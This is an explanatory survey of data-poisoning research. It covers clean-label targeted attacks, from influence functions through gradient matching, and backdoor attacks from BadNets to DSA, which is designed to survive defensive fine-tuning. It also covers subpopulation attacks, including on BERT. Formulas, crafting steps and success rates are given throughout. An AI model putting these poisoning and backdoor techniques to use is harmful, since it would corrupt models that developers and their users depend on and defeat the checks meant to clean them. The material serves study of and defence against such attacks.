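Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, were trying to find out which training examples are responsible for a given prediction. One could retrain the model without each example in turn, but that takes far too long. An influence function, a tool from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s, estimates the result from derivatives instead. If training gives an example $z = (x, y)$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the trained parameters move at the rate

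$$\frac{dw^{*}}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_w \ell(z, w^{*})$$

Here $\nabla_w \ell$ is the gradient of the example's loss, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. $H$ measures how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters in each direction, so an example has the most influence when its gradient points in a direction that the other examples constrain only weakly.

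For an attack, the useful quantity is how the loss on the target $z_t$ responds when the pixels of a training image change. Up to a factor of $1/n$, it is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_t) = -\nabla_w \ell(z_t, w^{*})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_w \ell(z, w^{*})$$

This gives one number per pixel, and its sign shows whether raising or lowering the pixel's value would increase the loss on the target. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, reduces the changes if the image looks different from the original, retrains the model, and repeats these steps up to 100 times.

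Koh and Liang tried this on Inception v3, an image network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. The classifier labelled 591 of 600 test images correctly, and they attacked each of those 591 separately. Altering a single training image flipped the prediction on 335 of them (57%). Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

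Koh and Liang also changed several predictions at once by altering a single training image. The change made the model misclassify 16 of 30 target pictures, all of the first author's dog. The altered image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model had lower confidence on it than on any other training image. Ambiguous examples have a high loss, so they strongly influence the model's parameters and make good poisons.

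The attack requires access to the model and its training data, and this experiment used a small training set of 1,800 images. Koh and Liang expected the attack to get harder as the set grew. They also noticed that the altered images were easier to detect from the network's internal values than by looking at them. Measured in pixels, an altered image moved by less than 1% of the average distance between an image and the centre of its class. Measured in the values that feed the last layer, it moved by about the average distance.

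### Feature collision

The network's earlier layers turn an image $x$ into a list of values called features, $\phi(x)$, and the last layer draws linear boundaries between these lists. If the developer freezes the earlier layers and trains only the last one, two images with nearly the same features will almost always get the same label, however different they look to a person.

Shafahi and colleagues built their attack on this. The attacker picks a target $x_t$ and a base image $x_b$ from the class that the model should wrongly report, then looks for a poison $p$ that looks like the base but has the target's features:

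$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|\phi(x) - \phi(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2$$

The first term pulls the poison towards the target in feature space. The second keeps it close to the base in pixel space, so that an annotator gives it the base's label. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm starts at the base image and alternates between two steps: it takes a gradient step to reduce the first term, then takes a weighted average of the result and the base image to reduce the second.

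The poison lies right beside the target, but when the developer trains on it, the last layer has to put it on the same side of the boundary as the base. The boundary rotates to do this, which usually puts the target on that side too.

Shafahi and colleagues used the same network and dog-and-fish task as Koh and Liang. They attacked 1,099 test images one at a time, each with a single added poison, and every attack succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, while accuracy on the test set fell from 99.5% by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The decision boundary turned by 23 degrees on average. This attack doesn't require the training data, but it does require the exact network that computes the features. An attacker could plausibly have that network when a developer builds on a well-known public one.

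Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting a 100% success rate in other settings. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. With more images than weights, the trained model might have misclassified the poison and classified the target correctly.

### What happens when the features change

In the next experiment, the developer retrained every layer. The model was a small version of AlexNet, an early image network, which had already learned CIFAR-10 and continued training on the poisoned data. A single poisoned image no longer worked. Before retraining, a poisoned frog had almost the same features as the target aeroplane, as intended. Afterwards, its features were close to those of other frogs, the target's were still close to those of other aeroplanes, and the final layer's decision boundary had barely moved.

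Feature collision exploits a flaw in the early layers, which map a poison picture that is plainly a frog to the features of an aeroplane. If those layers are frozen, training on the picture with the label "frog" can't correct the flaw, so the last layer fits the poison by moving the decision boundary. When all the layers can change, correcting the features is an easier way to fit the poison, and the target's prediction stays the same.

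To get round this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, at 30% opacity, before optimising it. They also used 50 poisons, each made from a different base image, so that the network could not easily find features that separated all of them from the target. When the attack succeeded, training moved the target into the wrong class along with the poisons. About 60% of attempts to have a bird classified as a dog succeeded. With aeroplanes as targets and frogs as poisons, the attack worked on 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes and on 70% of the 50 that the clean model was least sure about.

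The watermark partly brings back the easy attack, since each poison contains some of the target under the wrong label. In small CIFAR-10 images, the watermark is often hard to see at 30% opacity but noticeable at 50%. The attack failed when Shafahi and colleagues left out the watermark, the variety of bases or the optimisation.

### Attackers who don't know the network

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) argued that dividing attackers into white-box and black-box is too coarse. A commercial malware detector, for instance, may have a published architecture but private training data, and may use both known features, such as a program's system calls, and secret ones, such as its reputation score. Suciu and colleagues describe an attacker by four things, whose initials spell FAIL: the features the attacker knows, the algorithm used to craft poisons,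 the training instances the attacker has, and leverage, meaning which features the attacker can alter.

Their own attack, StingRay, has to satisfy four constraints:

- The poisons carry correct labels.
- Each one closely resembles ordinary training examples.
- Together they do little damage to other predictions, which Suciu and colleagues measure by dividing the poisoned model's performance by the clean model's.
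- They still work on the victim's model after the attacker has tested them only on a surrogate built with partial knowledge.

StingRay can be used against models other than neural networks and with data other than images. Suciu and colleagues implemented it against four applications that between them used a convolutional network, a linear support vector machine and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees). Shafahi and colleagues criticized it for needing a lot of poison. Networks train on small batches of examples, and they say StingRay's poisons must make up at least 12.5% of every batch, whereas feature collision used less than 0.1% of the data.

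Feature collision works poorly against an unknown network. Two networks compute different features, so a poison whose features closely match the target's in one may be far from it in the other. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found that trying to fix this by crafting each poison against many surrogate networks at once puts too many constraints on a single image. Hundreds or thousands of features have to match the target's in every surrogate, and the optimisation ends up adding visible traces of the target to the poison. In one of their examples, images of hooks acquired the tail of a fish.

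Their attack, Convex Polytope, surrounds the target with several poisons instead of placing each one on top of it. Suppose a linear classifier assigns all $k$ poisons to one class. The region it assigns to that class is convex, which means that it contains every point lying between points it already contains. So if the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features,

$$\phi(x_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, \phi(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1,$$

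the classifier must put the target in that class too. Zhu and colleagues prove the converse as well. If the target lies outside the shape that the poisons span, some linear classifier will accept all the poisons and still reject the target. Surrounding the target is therefore exactly what an attacker needs for a guarantee, and it lets the poisons lie much further from the target than a collision would.

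To find such poisons, the attacker trains $m$ surrogates and minimises the gap between the target and the nearest weighted average in each:

$$\min_{\{c^{(i)}\},\,\{p_j\}}\; \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t) - \sum_{j} c^{(i)}_j\, \phi^{(i)}(p_j)\big\|^2}{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)\big\|^2}$$

The poison images are the same for every surrogate, but the weights may differ. The algorithm finds the best weights for the current images, takes one gradient step on the pixels, clips any pixel that has moved too far from its value in the base image, and repeats.

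Zhu and colleagues tested this on networks trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images. The victim then fine-tuned the last layer on another 500 images, five of which were poisoned images of ships. Each attack aimed to have one photograph of a frog classified as a ship, and 50 such photographs were targeted separately. The attacker had 18 surrogate networks covering six architectures, and the victim networks included two other architectures. Feature collision succeeded at most half the time against every victim network, while Convex Polytope succeeded close to or more than 50% of the time against most of them.

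The guarantee assumes that the victim's classifier gives the poisons the intended label. Zhu and colleagues chose fine-tuning settings that made the victim overfit, but even so the assumption often fails. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) reports later experiments with a closely related attack, in which the fine-tuned victims labelled only about 84% of the poisons as ships when five were used.

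Retraining all the layers cut Convex Polytope's success rate almost to zero, much as it had defeated the single collision. Zhu and colleagues recovered much of the loss by surrounding the target in the outputs of several layers instead of only the last. More than 60% of these attacks succeeded when the victim's architecture was among the surrogates. GoogLeNet, whose design was unlike any of the surrogates in that test, remained very hard to attack.

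### Putting the target in the middle

Convex Polytope stops improving as soon as the target is just inside the shape, where a small difference between the surrogate and the victim can put it outside again. Aghakhani and colleagues fixed this by setting all the weights to $1/k$, so that the attacker minimises the distance between the target and the poisons' average:

$$\min_{\{p_j\}}\; \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} \phi^{(i)}(p_j)\big\|^2}{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)\big\|^2}$$

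They tried nine sets of unequal weights to check that the centring mattered, and not just fixing the weights. The more unequal sets generally did worse.

Fixing the weights also removes the slowest step of the algorithm, which cut the average time to craft five poisons from 1,002 minutes to 47. On the same frogs and ships, a version that averages several randomised passes through each surrogate had a higher success rate than Convex Polytope, by about 7 percentage points when the victim retrained only the last layer and by 26.75 points when the victim retrained every layer.

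Aghakhani and colleagues also tested different numbers of poisons and different limits on pixel changes, in shorter runs where the victim retrained only the last layer. With three poisons among the 500 fine-tuning images, 28% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 42.5% with five and 57.75% with ten. With five poisons, raising the pixel limit from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the success rate from 4.5% to about 40%, but raising it further to 0.3 added only about three percentage points. The success rate averaged 40.83% across all 90 pairs of classes, with five targets each, compared with 47.25% for the original pair, frogs and ships.

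The attacker's knowledge of the training data matters more than any of this. In these tests, the attacker trained the surrogates on the same images used to train the victim's network. When the two training sets shared no images, the success rate fell to between 20% and 25%, and Bullseye Polytope barely outperformed its predecessor.

Aghakhani and colleagues also targeted physical objects, whose exact appearance the attacker can't foresee. They used photographs of cars on a turntable, taken every three or four degrees. They crafted five poisons using the average features of five views of a car, then tested whether the victim's model would classify the car as a frog from other angles. It did so 49.56% of the time when the victim retrained only the last layer, over 16 percentage points more than when they used the same number of poisons based on a single view. The backgrounds and lighting in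 these photographs are far more uniform than those a street camera would capture.

### Looking ahead through training

All the polytope attacks assume that the victim starts from an existing network. If the victim instead trains from random parameters, there are no fixed features in which the poisons can collide with the target, so the attacker has to solve the full two-level problem.

MetaPoison deals with this by simulating a short stretch of training. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, take a partly trained surrogate with parameters $w_0$, run two training steps on the poisoned data, and then ask how changing the poisons would have changed the loss for the attacker's answer $y_p$ on the target:

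$$w_1 = w_0 - \alpha \nabla_w L(D \cup P,\, w_0), \qquad w_2 = w_1 - \alpha \nabla_w L(D \cup P,\, w_1)$$

$$P \leftarrow P - \beta\, \nabla_P\, \ell\big(f(x_t; w_2),\, y_p\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. A full training run has far more than two steps, and earlier researchers had simulated 60 to 200 steps for deep networks without success. Huang and colleagues argue that the first few steps provide most of the useful information and that later ones mainly add numerical error.

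Poisons crafted on one surrogate overfit to it and fail on a network that starts from different random parameters. MetaPoison therefore uses 24 surrogates at different stages of training and averages the result over all of them. After each update to the poisons, it trains every surrogate a little further and restarts any that have finished training. The poisons then have to move a model toward the attacker's chosen prediction at any stage of training and from any starting parameters.

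Huang and colleagues first repeated Shafahi and colleagues' test in which the victim fine-tunes every layer on all of CIFAR-10. MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images and needed no watermark. The poisons' features did not coincide with the target's, or even lie among those of the target's class.

They then trained victim networks from scratch, altering a small share of the dog pictures to make the network classify a particular bird as a dog, or of the frog pictures to make it classify an aeroplane as a frog. For each pair of classes, they attacked ten targets and trained six victims per target. With 1% of the training set poisoned, between 40% and 90% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the architecture and the classes. Success fell sharply between 1% and 0.1%, although on one network even a single altered dog picture occasionally worked. Poisons that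 Huang and colleagues made by feature collision failed at every amount of poison they tested.

Huang and colleagues also used the same method to alter pictures of birds so that a target bird would no longer be classified as a bird. Someone might alter photographs of their own face in this way to avoid being recognized later. The attack worked on all 20 victims, but they counted any wrong answer as a success, and their 10% budget was enough to cover every bird in the CIFAR-10 training set.

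They tested the attack on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on uploaded data without disclosing the model's architecture or settings. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time.

### Matching gradients

MetaPoison requires a lot of computation because every update of the poisons involves simulated training on two dozen networks. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), which shares several authors with MetaPoison, estimates that one attack takes the equivalent of about 8,900 passes through the training set. For ImageNet, that would mean more than 500 days on a graphics processor.

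Their cheaper method goes back to the mislabelled copy of the target and asks why it works. When the victim trains on the copy, each step moves the parameters against the gradient of its loss, $g_t = \nabla_w \ell(f(x_t; w), y_p)$. The attacker can't insert the copy, but any set of training examples with the same gradient would have the same effect. For a small step of size $\alpha$ against a training gradient $g$, the loss for the attacker's answer on the target changes by about

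$$\Delta \ell \approx -\alpha\, \langle g_t,\, g \rangle$$

So the loss falls whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Gradient lengths vary enormously during training, which makes an exact match hopeless, and Geiping and colleagues therefore match only the direction. They minimise

$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_P\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_P\|}, \qquad g_P = \sum_{i=1}^{|P|} \nabla_w \ell\big(f(x_i + \delta_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

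where $\delta_i$ is the small change to the $i$-th poison. $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when the directions agree and 1 when they are at right angles.

Gradient matching resembles Koh and Liang's calculation. Without $H^{-1}$, their influence formula reduces to the product of the target's gradient and the training example's gradient, which gradient matching maximises after adjusting for length. Dropping $H^{-1}$ makes the method practical for all the parameters of a large network. Gradient matching also resembles Gradient Canceling, the availability attack of Lu and colleagues, but that attack has to make training converge to one particular set of parameters, whereas gradient matching only has to keep moving the parameters in a useful direction.

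The attacker starts from one network trained on clean data and keeps its parameters fixed. The steps are as follows:

1. Choose the images to poison from the class $y_p$ and give each a small random change.
2. Shift, crop and perhaps mirror each poison at random, as the victim's own training might.
3. Compute $\mathcal{B}$ and adjust the pixels to reduce it, keeping every pixel within the limit.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 250 times, then run the whole procedure again from new random changes, eight times in all, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

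Feature collision fails when the model is retrained because the layers that compute the features learn to distinguish the poison from the target. Gradient matching does not require the poison to keep any particular features. The target gradient $g_t$ covers the parameters of every layer, so training on the poisons changes the early layers as well as the last one, moving the features in the direction the attacker wants.

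The attacker aligns the gradients at one set of parameters, but the victim's model passes through thousands of others during training. Geiping and colleagues prove that each step lowers the loss on the target if the alignment persists and the steps are small enough. They can't prove that the alignment persists, so they measured it. On a ResNet-18 with poisoned data, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training, whereas on clean data it turned negative after an early phase.

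### Results from scratch

Geiping and colleagues tested four poison-crafting methods against victim models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned. Each figure in the table is an average over ten targets, with eight newly trained victim models for each target. The limit is the largest permitted change to any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Method | Six-layer network, limit 32 | ResNet-18, limit 16 |
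|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |

The two collision methods did reasonably well on the shallow network and almost never worked on the deep one. Part of that difference may come from the pixel limit, which was twice as high for the shallow network. MetaPoison did less well here than in its own paper, where the victim models were by default trained without shifting or mirroring the images.

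Developers use that kind of random alteration to get more out of their data, and it strongly affects how often the attack succeeds. Gradient matching succeeded every time when neither the attacker nor the victim altered the images. Success fell to 32.5% when only the victim altered them, and recovered to 91.25% when the attacker accounted for the alterations while crafting the poisoned images.

Ten targets is a small sample, and Xu and colleagues later found substantial variation between targets. A benchmark by other researchers is broader, with 100 fixed scenarios and a pixel limit of 8. Geiping and colleagues report that on this benchmark, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18, the architecture used to craft the poisons, while earlier attacks never succeeded. The same poisons worked 36% of the time on MobileNet-V2, which has a similar design, and 8% on VGG11, which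 is built differently. Crafting the poisons on a mixture of all three architectures raised the VGG11 figure to 35%.

Aghakhani and colleagues report that in the same benchmark's from-scratch test on TinyImageNet, a different set of images, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time, 12 percentage points more than gradient matching. Attacks that depend on features can evidently still work in some conditions when a model is trained from scratch, which doesn't fit the explanation that collision fails because the features are repaired.

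Geiping and colleagues report that gradient matching was also the first method to work on deep networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet. Crafting the poisons took less than four hours on a graphics processor, because the attacker can use a public network and compute gradients only for the poisons. The attack succeeded 80% of the time against ResNet-18 with 0.05% of the images poisoned and a pixel limit of 8.

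All the poisons come from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Huang and colleagues point out that if the classes are equal in size, each holds only 0.1% of the data. A budget of 0.05% is therefore about half of that class's training images. In CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, 1% of the data is a tenth of one class. An attacker who scatters pictures on the web might find such a budget harder to reach than its share of the whole dataset suggests.

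Google's service was a harder test here too. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a copy of ImageNet poisoned for one target, with 0.1% of the images altered and pixel changes limited to 32, and had the service train five models. All five models ranked the attacker's label among their top five answers, but only one ranked it first.

### Unlabelled images, captions and other data

Developers often can't afford to have people label all their data. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one. The leading methods of 2021 guessed a label for each unlabelled image and then trained the model on that guess. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an attack that exploits this guessing. The attacker adds only unlabelled images, so reviewers have no added labels to check. If the model guesses the label the attacker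 wants for one of these images, training reinforces that guess as though a person had supplied it.

This attack needs control of 0.1% of the unlabelled data, whereas, according to the paper, clean-label attacks on ordinary supervised training need 1% of the labelled data. An unlabelled collection may be many times larger than a labelled one, so a tenth of the share need not mean a tenth of the images. But unlabelled data usually come from unvetted sources, so an attacker may find 0.1% of them easier to supply than 1% of a set that annotators have gone through.

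Image-text models learn by matching pictures with their captions, usually taken from the web without anyone checking the pairs. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) argues that earlier poisoning attacks were limited in practice mainly by the need to get poisons into curated data sets, and shows that targeted poisoning also works on uncurated ones. The caption acts as the label in this kind of training, and someone who publishes a picture usually writes its caption too, so the attacker regains the control over labels that clean-label attacks were designed not to need.

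Attacks on tables and text differ from image attacks because their inputs can be harder to alter imperceptibly. For example, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies an attack that changes the labels of training examples. The target itself cannot appear in the training data under any label, which rules out the easy attack of training the model on the target with the wrong label. For images, the methods published from 2018 to 2020 remain standard. *SAGE* (2026), for instance, used feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching as representative clean-label attacks.

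## Experiments that give the attacker lasting control of a classifier

After a targeted attack on one photograph, an attacker who wants to change a different prediction has to poison the model again. A subpopulation attack instead changes predictions on a whole natural group, such as photographs of bearded men, including photographs the attacker has never seen. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose which inputs to target after the model is deployed, by adding the trigger to any input they can modify.

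*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes subpopulation attacks as a middle ground between targeted and availability attacks. The attack is targeted when the subpopulation is a single known input, and it is an availability attack when the subpopulation includes every input.

### How a classifier learns a trigger

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated backdoors in neural networks, starting with MNIST digits. Their simplest attack has four steps:

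1. Pick a random share of the training images and copy them.
2. Light up one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, which is dark in every ordinary image.
3. Give the copies the attacker's label, for instance "3" for every 7.
4. Train the network on the originals and the copies together.

A simplified classifier shows why this works. Suppose its score for class $c$ is

$$s_c(x) + u_c\, t(x)$$

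where $s_c(x)$ depends on the shape of the digit and $t(x)$ is 1 if the corner pixel is lit and 0 if it is dark. In ordinary images $t(x) = 0$, so the weights $u_c$ have no effect on the scores, and the loss on those images gives training no reason to change them. The poisoned 7s labelled "3" have a high loss at first. Training could lower it by changing what the classifier makes of the shape of a 7, but that would raise the loss on thousands of ordinary 7s. Raising $u_3$ lowers the loss on the poisons at no cost to any other example. Training therefore raises $u_3$ relative to $u_7$ until, for the poisoned images,

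$$u_3 - u_7 > s_7(x) - s_3(x)$$

From then on, the lit pixel outweighs the digit's shape. The pixel has the same effect on a 7 that the classifier has never seen, so the attacker can choose inputs after deployment. Accuracy on ordinary digits barely changes because those digits never activate the new weights.

A real network has no separate term for the trigger, so it has to learn to detect the trigger with its existing parts. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their poisoned networks that appeared to do nothing except detect the trigger. Networks can also learn more than the simple formula allows. In one attack, the trigger made the network classify each digit as the next one up. No fixed set of weights $u_c$ could do this, because the effect of the trigger depends on the digit. The network gave the attacker's answer on 99.44% of images with the trigger, and its error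 rate on ordinary images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a clean network.

Gu and colleagues also tested all 90 ways of making the classifier label one digit as another. At most 0.09% of the triggered images did not get the attacker's label, and the error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

These attacks still worked when poisons made up only 10% of the training set. That is a large share for an outsider to supply, but Gu and colleagues assumed the attacker was a company training the network for a customer. Such an attacker controls the whole training process, and in some runs Gu and colleagues changed the step size or batch size to make the training error converge. Later results show that the attack can work with fewer poisons and without control over training. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, tested the BadNets method on CIFAR-10 as a comparison for their own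 attack, with a victim who trained the network normally. Poisoning 250 images (0.5%) gave BadNets a 100% success rate, and the network classified 91.3% of ordinary images correctly.

### Road signs and retraining

Gu and colleagues next attacked a network that finds American road signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. They added copies of stop sign images to the training data, with the trigger on the sign and the label "speed limit". The trained networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed limits, depending on the trigger. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note on it, the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

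Average accuracy on ordinary signs was 90.0% for the clean network and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the poisoned ones. But with the bomb as the trigger, accuracy on one class, ordinary speed-limit signs, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

The backdoor partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues retrained only the final layers of a backdoored network for American signs, using clean photographs of Swedish signs in five classes. The neurons that recognised the trigger were in the layers they left unchanged, and still responded to it afterwards. The retrained network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than one built on a clean American network (72.7%). With the trigger on the signs, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network built on the clean one.

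That is much weaker control than before, since the network still classified most triggered signs correctly. The attacker can strengthen it by multiplying the weights that feed the trigger neurons before publishing the network. Multiplying them by 20 reduced accuracy to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs, but also to 68.3% on ordinary signs. This step is model poisoning because it alters the parameters directly, and only someone who supplies the network can do it.

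Attackers who can only add training examples have also planted backdoors that work on physical objects. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), which appeared a few months after *BadNets*, reports success rates above 90% after adding a small number of poisons to the training set. It focuses mainly on authentication, where a backdoor could let the wrong person in. Several defences tested in the paper failed to find either the poisons or the triggered inputs.

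### Triggers on correctly labelled examples

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that a defender can find obviously mislabelled poisons, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit", by checking labels, measuring the influence of each training example, or looking for examples whose features don't match their class. A clean-label backdoor avoids the mismatch but is harder to plant.

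An attacker who wants triggered images to be classed as dogs gains little by adding the trigger to ordinary photographs of dogs. The network can already recognise the dogs, so the loss on these images is low and training does little to link the trigger to the label. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) solved this by making the dogs hard for the network to recognise before adding the trigger. They altered each image, either with small changes computed to confuse a classifier or with a generative model, so that it still looked plausible to a person but its ordinary features were of little help to the network. The easiest way for the network to fit these images is to learn that the trigger means "dog".

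The trigger doesn't have to appear in the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack, which adapts feature collision. The attacker takes correctly labelled images from the desired class and alters them slightly until their features are close to those of other images that carry the trigger. A network trained on the altered images associates those features with the desired class, and the attacker reveals the trigger only when using it. The survey also describes a version for text in which none of the poisoned sentences contain the trigger words, so searching the training set for a suspicious phrase would not find them.

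Correct labels usually make a backdoor less effective. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label backdoors need a larger share of poisons than those with altered labels and still succeed less often. The attack in *Narcissus* (2022), however, poisoned only 0.5% of the desired class, or 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in a set of 50,000. The trigger worked on images from any class, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same as with clean training. The attacker needs only some representative examples of the desired class, while earlier clean-label backdoors relied on knowing the entire training set.

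### Keeping the backdoor after the defender retrains

A developer who suspects a backdoor can fine-tune the finished model on a small set of trusted images. Wang and colleagues found that this almost completely removed the earlier backdoors they tested. After one such fine-tuning, the success rate of the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to between 0% and 5.3%, depending on the number of poisoned images. The researchers set out to design a trigger that would still work after fine-tuning.

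Their analysis starts from an ideal classifier, one that has learned exactly how often each label goes with each input in the poisoned data. Let $\eta$ be the poisoned share, $p(x)$ how common the input $x$ is among ordinary inputs, $q(x)$ how common it is among triggered ones, and $c(x)$ the probability that a clean classifier gives to the attacker's label. The ideal classifier then gives the attacker's label the probability

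$$\frac{(1-\eta)\,p(x)\,c(x) + \eta\, q(x)}{(1-\eta)\,p(x) + \eta\, q(x)}$$

If the poisoned share is 1% and the clean classifier would never give an input the attacker's label, the probability of that label after poisoning depends on how common the input is among triggered images compared with ordinary ones. The probability is 1% if the input is equally common in both groups, about 50% if it is a hundred times more common among triggered images, and 91% if it is a thousand times more common. An input that occurs only with the trigger always gets the attacker's label, however small the poisoned share. An ordinary input that could never result from adding the trigger keeps the probability the clean classifier would give it. The attacker can therefore make the trigger reliable and leave accuracy unchanged by ensuring that triggered images rarely resemble ordinary ones.

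Wang and colleagues argue that the same placement protects the backdoor from fine-tuning. An image with a barely visible change can still have features close to those of many clean images. Fine-tuning on clean images then corrects the model's behaviour in that region, but corrects it little in regions where clean images are rare.

DSA (density-aware sample-specific attack) uses a network that produces a different trigger for each image, changing no pixel by more than 4 on the 0–255 scale. It alternates between estimating how common the current triggered images are among clean ones and adjusting the trigger network to make them less common while the classifier still gives them the attacker's label. The table shows the results with 1% of the training images poisoned. The defence is feature shift tuning, the strongest fine-tuning method tested, with a clean set equal to 2% of the training set.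 The last column gives the highest success rate among six earlier attacks after the same defence.

| Data | Clean accuracy with DSA | DSA success before defence | DSA success after defence | Best earlier attack after defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.9% | 100% | 96.7% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 90.6% | 100% | 79.4% | 8.6% |
| GTSRB (German road signs) | 94.2% | 99.5% | 40.2% | 0.4% |
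| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 84.8% | 99.9% | 43.3% | 3.1% |

Across all four data sets and budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 5%, the advantage over the best earlier attack ranged from about 30 to 100 percentage points, though the abstract gives a narrower range of 50 to 85. The improvement is in how well the backdoor survives defences, since several older attacks did about as well before any defence was applied.

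DSA has two weaknesses for an attacker. The poisons carry altered labels, so a reviewer could notice a truck labelled "aeroplane" even though the trigger is invisible. The attacker also needs a good surrogate classifier to design the triggers. When Wang and colleagues used a small surrogate on CIFAR-10, the attack worked before defence, but its success rate fell to 12.87% after fine-tuning, compared with 78.68% for the largest surrogate tested.

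### Attacking a natural group

A subpopulation attack needs no trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to change any inputs after training. Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who can only add training examples and has never seen the victim's training data or parameters. The attacker has separate data from the same source and, in most of the experiments, knows the model's architecture.

The attacker first writes a rule $F$ that determines which inputs belong to the group. Jagielski and colleagues tried two methods. FeatureMatch uses known attributes, such as everyone with a given race, sex and level of education. ClusterMatch doesn't need annotated attributes. The attacker trains a surrogate on the separate data, takes the features from its last layer and compresses them to ten numbers per example. A standard clustering method then sorts the examples into 100 groups. The groups needn't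 correspond to any category a person would name, though some do, such as a group of face photographs that consisted mostly of older white men.

To make the poisons, the attacker takes members of the group from the separate data and gives them all the same wrong label. Success is the rise in the error rate within the group, which Jagielski and colleagues call target damage:

$$\Pr[f_{\text{poisoned}}(x) \neq y \mid F(x)=1] \;-\; \Pr[f_{\text{clean}}(x) \neq y \mid F(x)=1]$$

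Collateral damage is the same difference for inputs outside the group, where $F(x)=0$. Both kinds of damage are measured on test examples the attacker has never used.

The table shows the results for groups found by clustering. Each figure is an average over the five worst-affected groups, in percentage points. "Last layers" means the victim retrained only the end of an existing network, and "all layers" means the victim retrained the whole network.

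| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Target damage, one poison per group member | Target damage, two per member | Collateral damage, one per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), small network | 83.7% | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 80.3% | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, all layers | 86.3% | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace (sex from a photograph), VGG-16, last layers | 84.6% | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
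| UTKFace, VGG-16, all layers | 96.3% | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| IMDB (film reviews), BERT, last layers | 88.9% | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| IMDB, BERT, all layers | 91.3% | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |

The attacks used few poisons. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, adding 126 poisons to 25,000 clean images raised the error in one group by about 74 percentage points. The attacks did more damage to networks with more trainable parameters, perhaps because these networks learn separate rules for separate groups. On film reviews, one poison per group member had little effect when the victim retrained only BERT's last layers, but raised the error in the worst-hit group by about 20 percentage points when the victim retrained every layer.

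These results are for the groups that the attack harmed most, selected afterward. UTKFace has only 6,054 test images, or about 60 for each of 100 groups, so chance errors on a few images can move a group's error rate by several points. An attacker who picks a group in advance should expect a weaker effect. When Jagielski and colleagues defined groups by recorded attributes instead of clusters, the attack was usually weaker, though still serious. On the income data, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% with two poisons per group member.

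The attack also does more damage when the attacker knows the model's architecture. When the attacker used ResNet-50 instead of VGG-16 to find the clusters, target damage on VGG-16 fell from more than 60 points to about 16.

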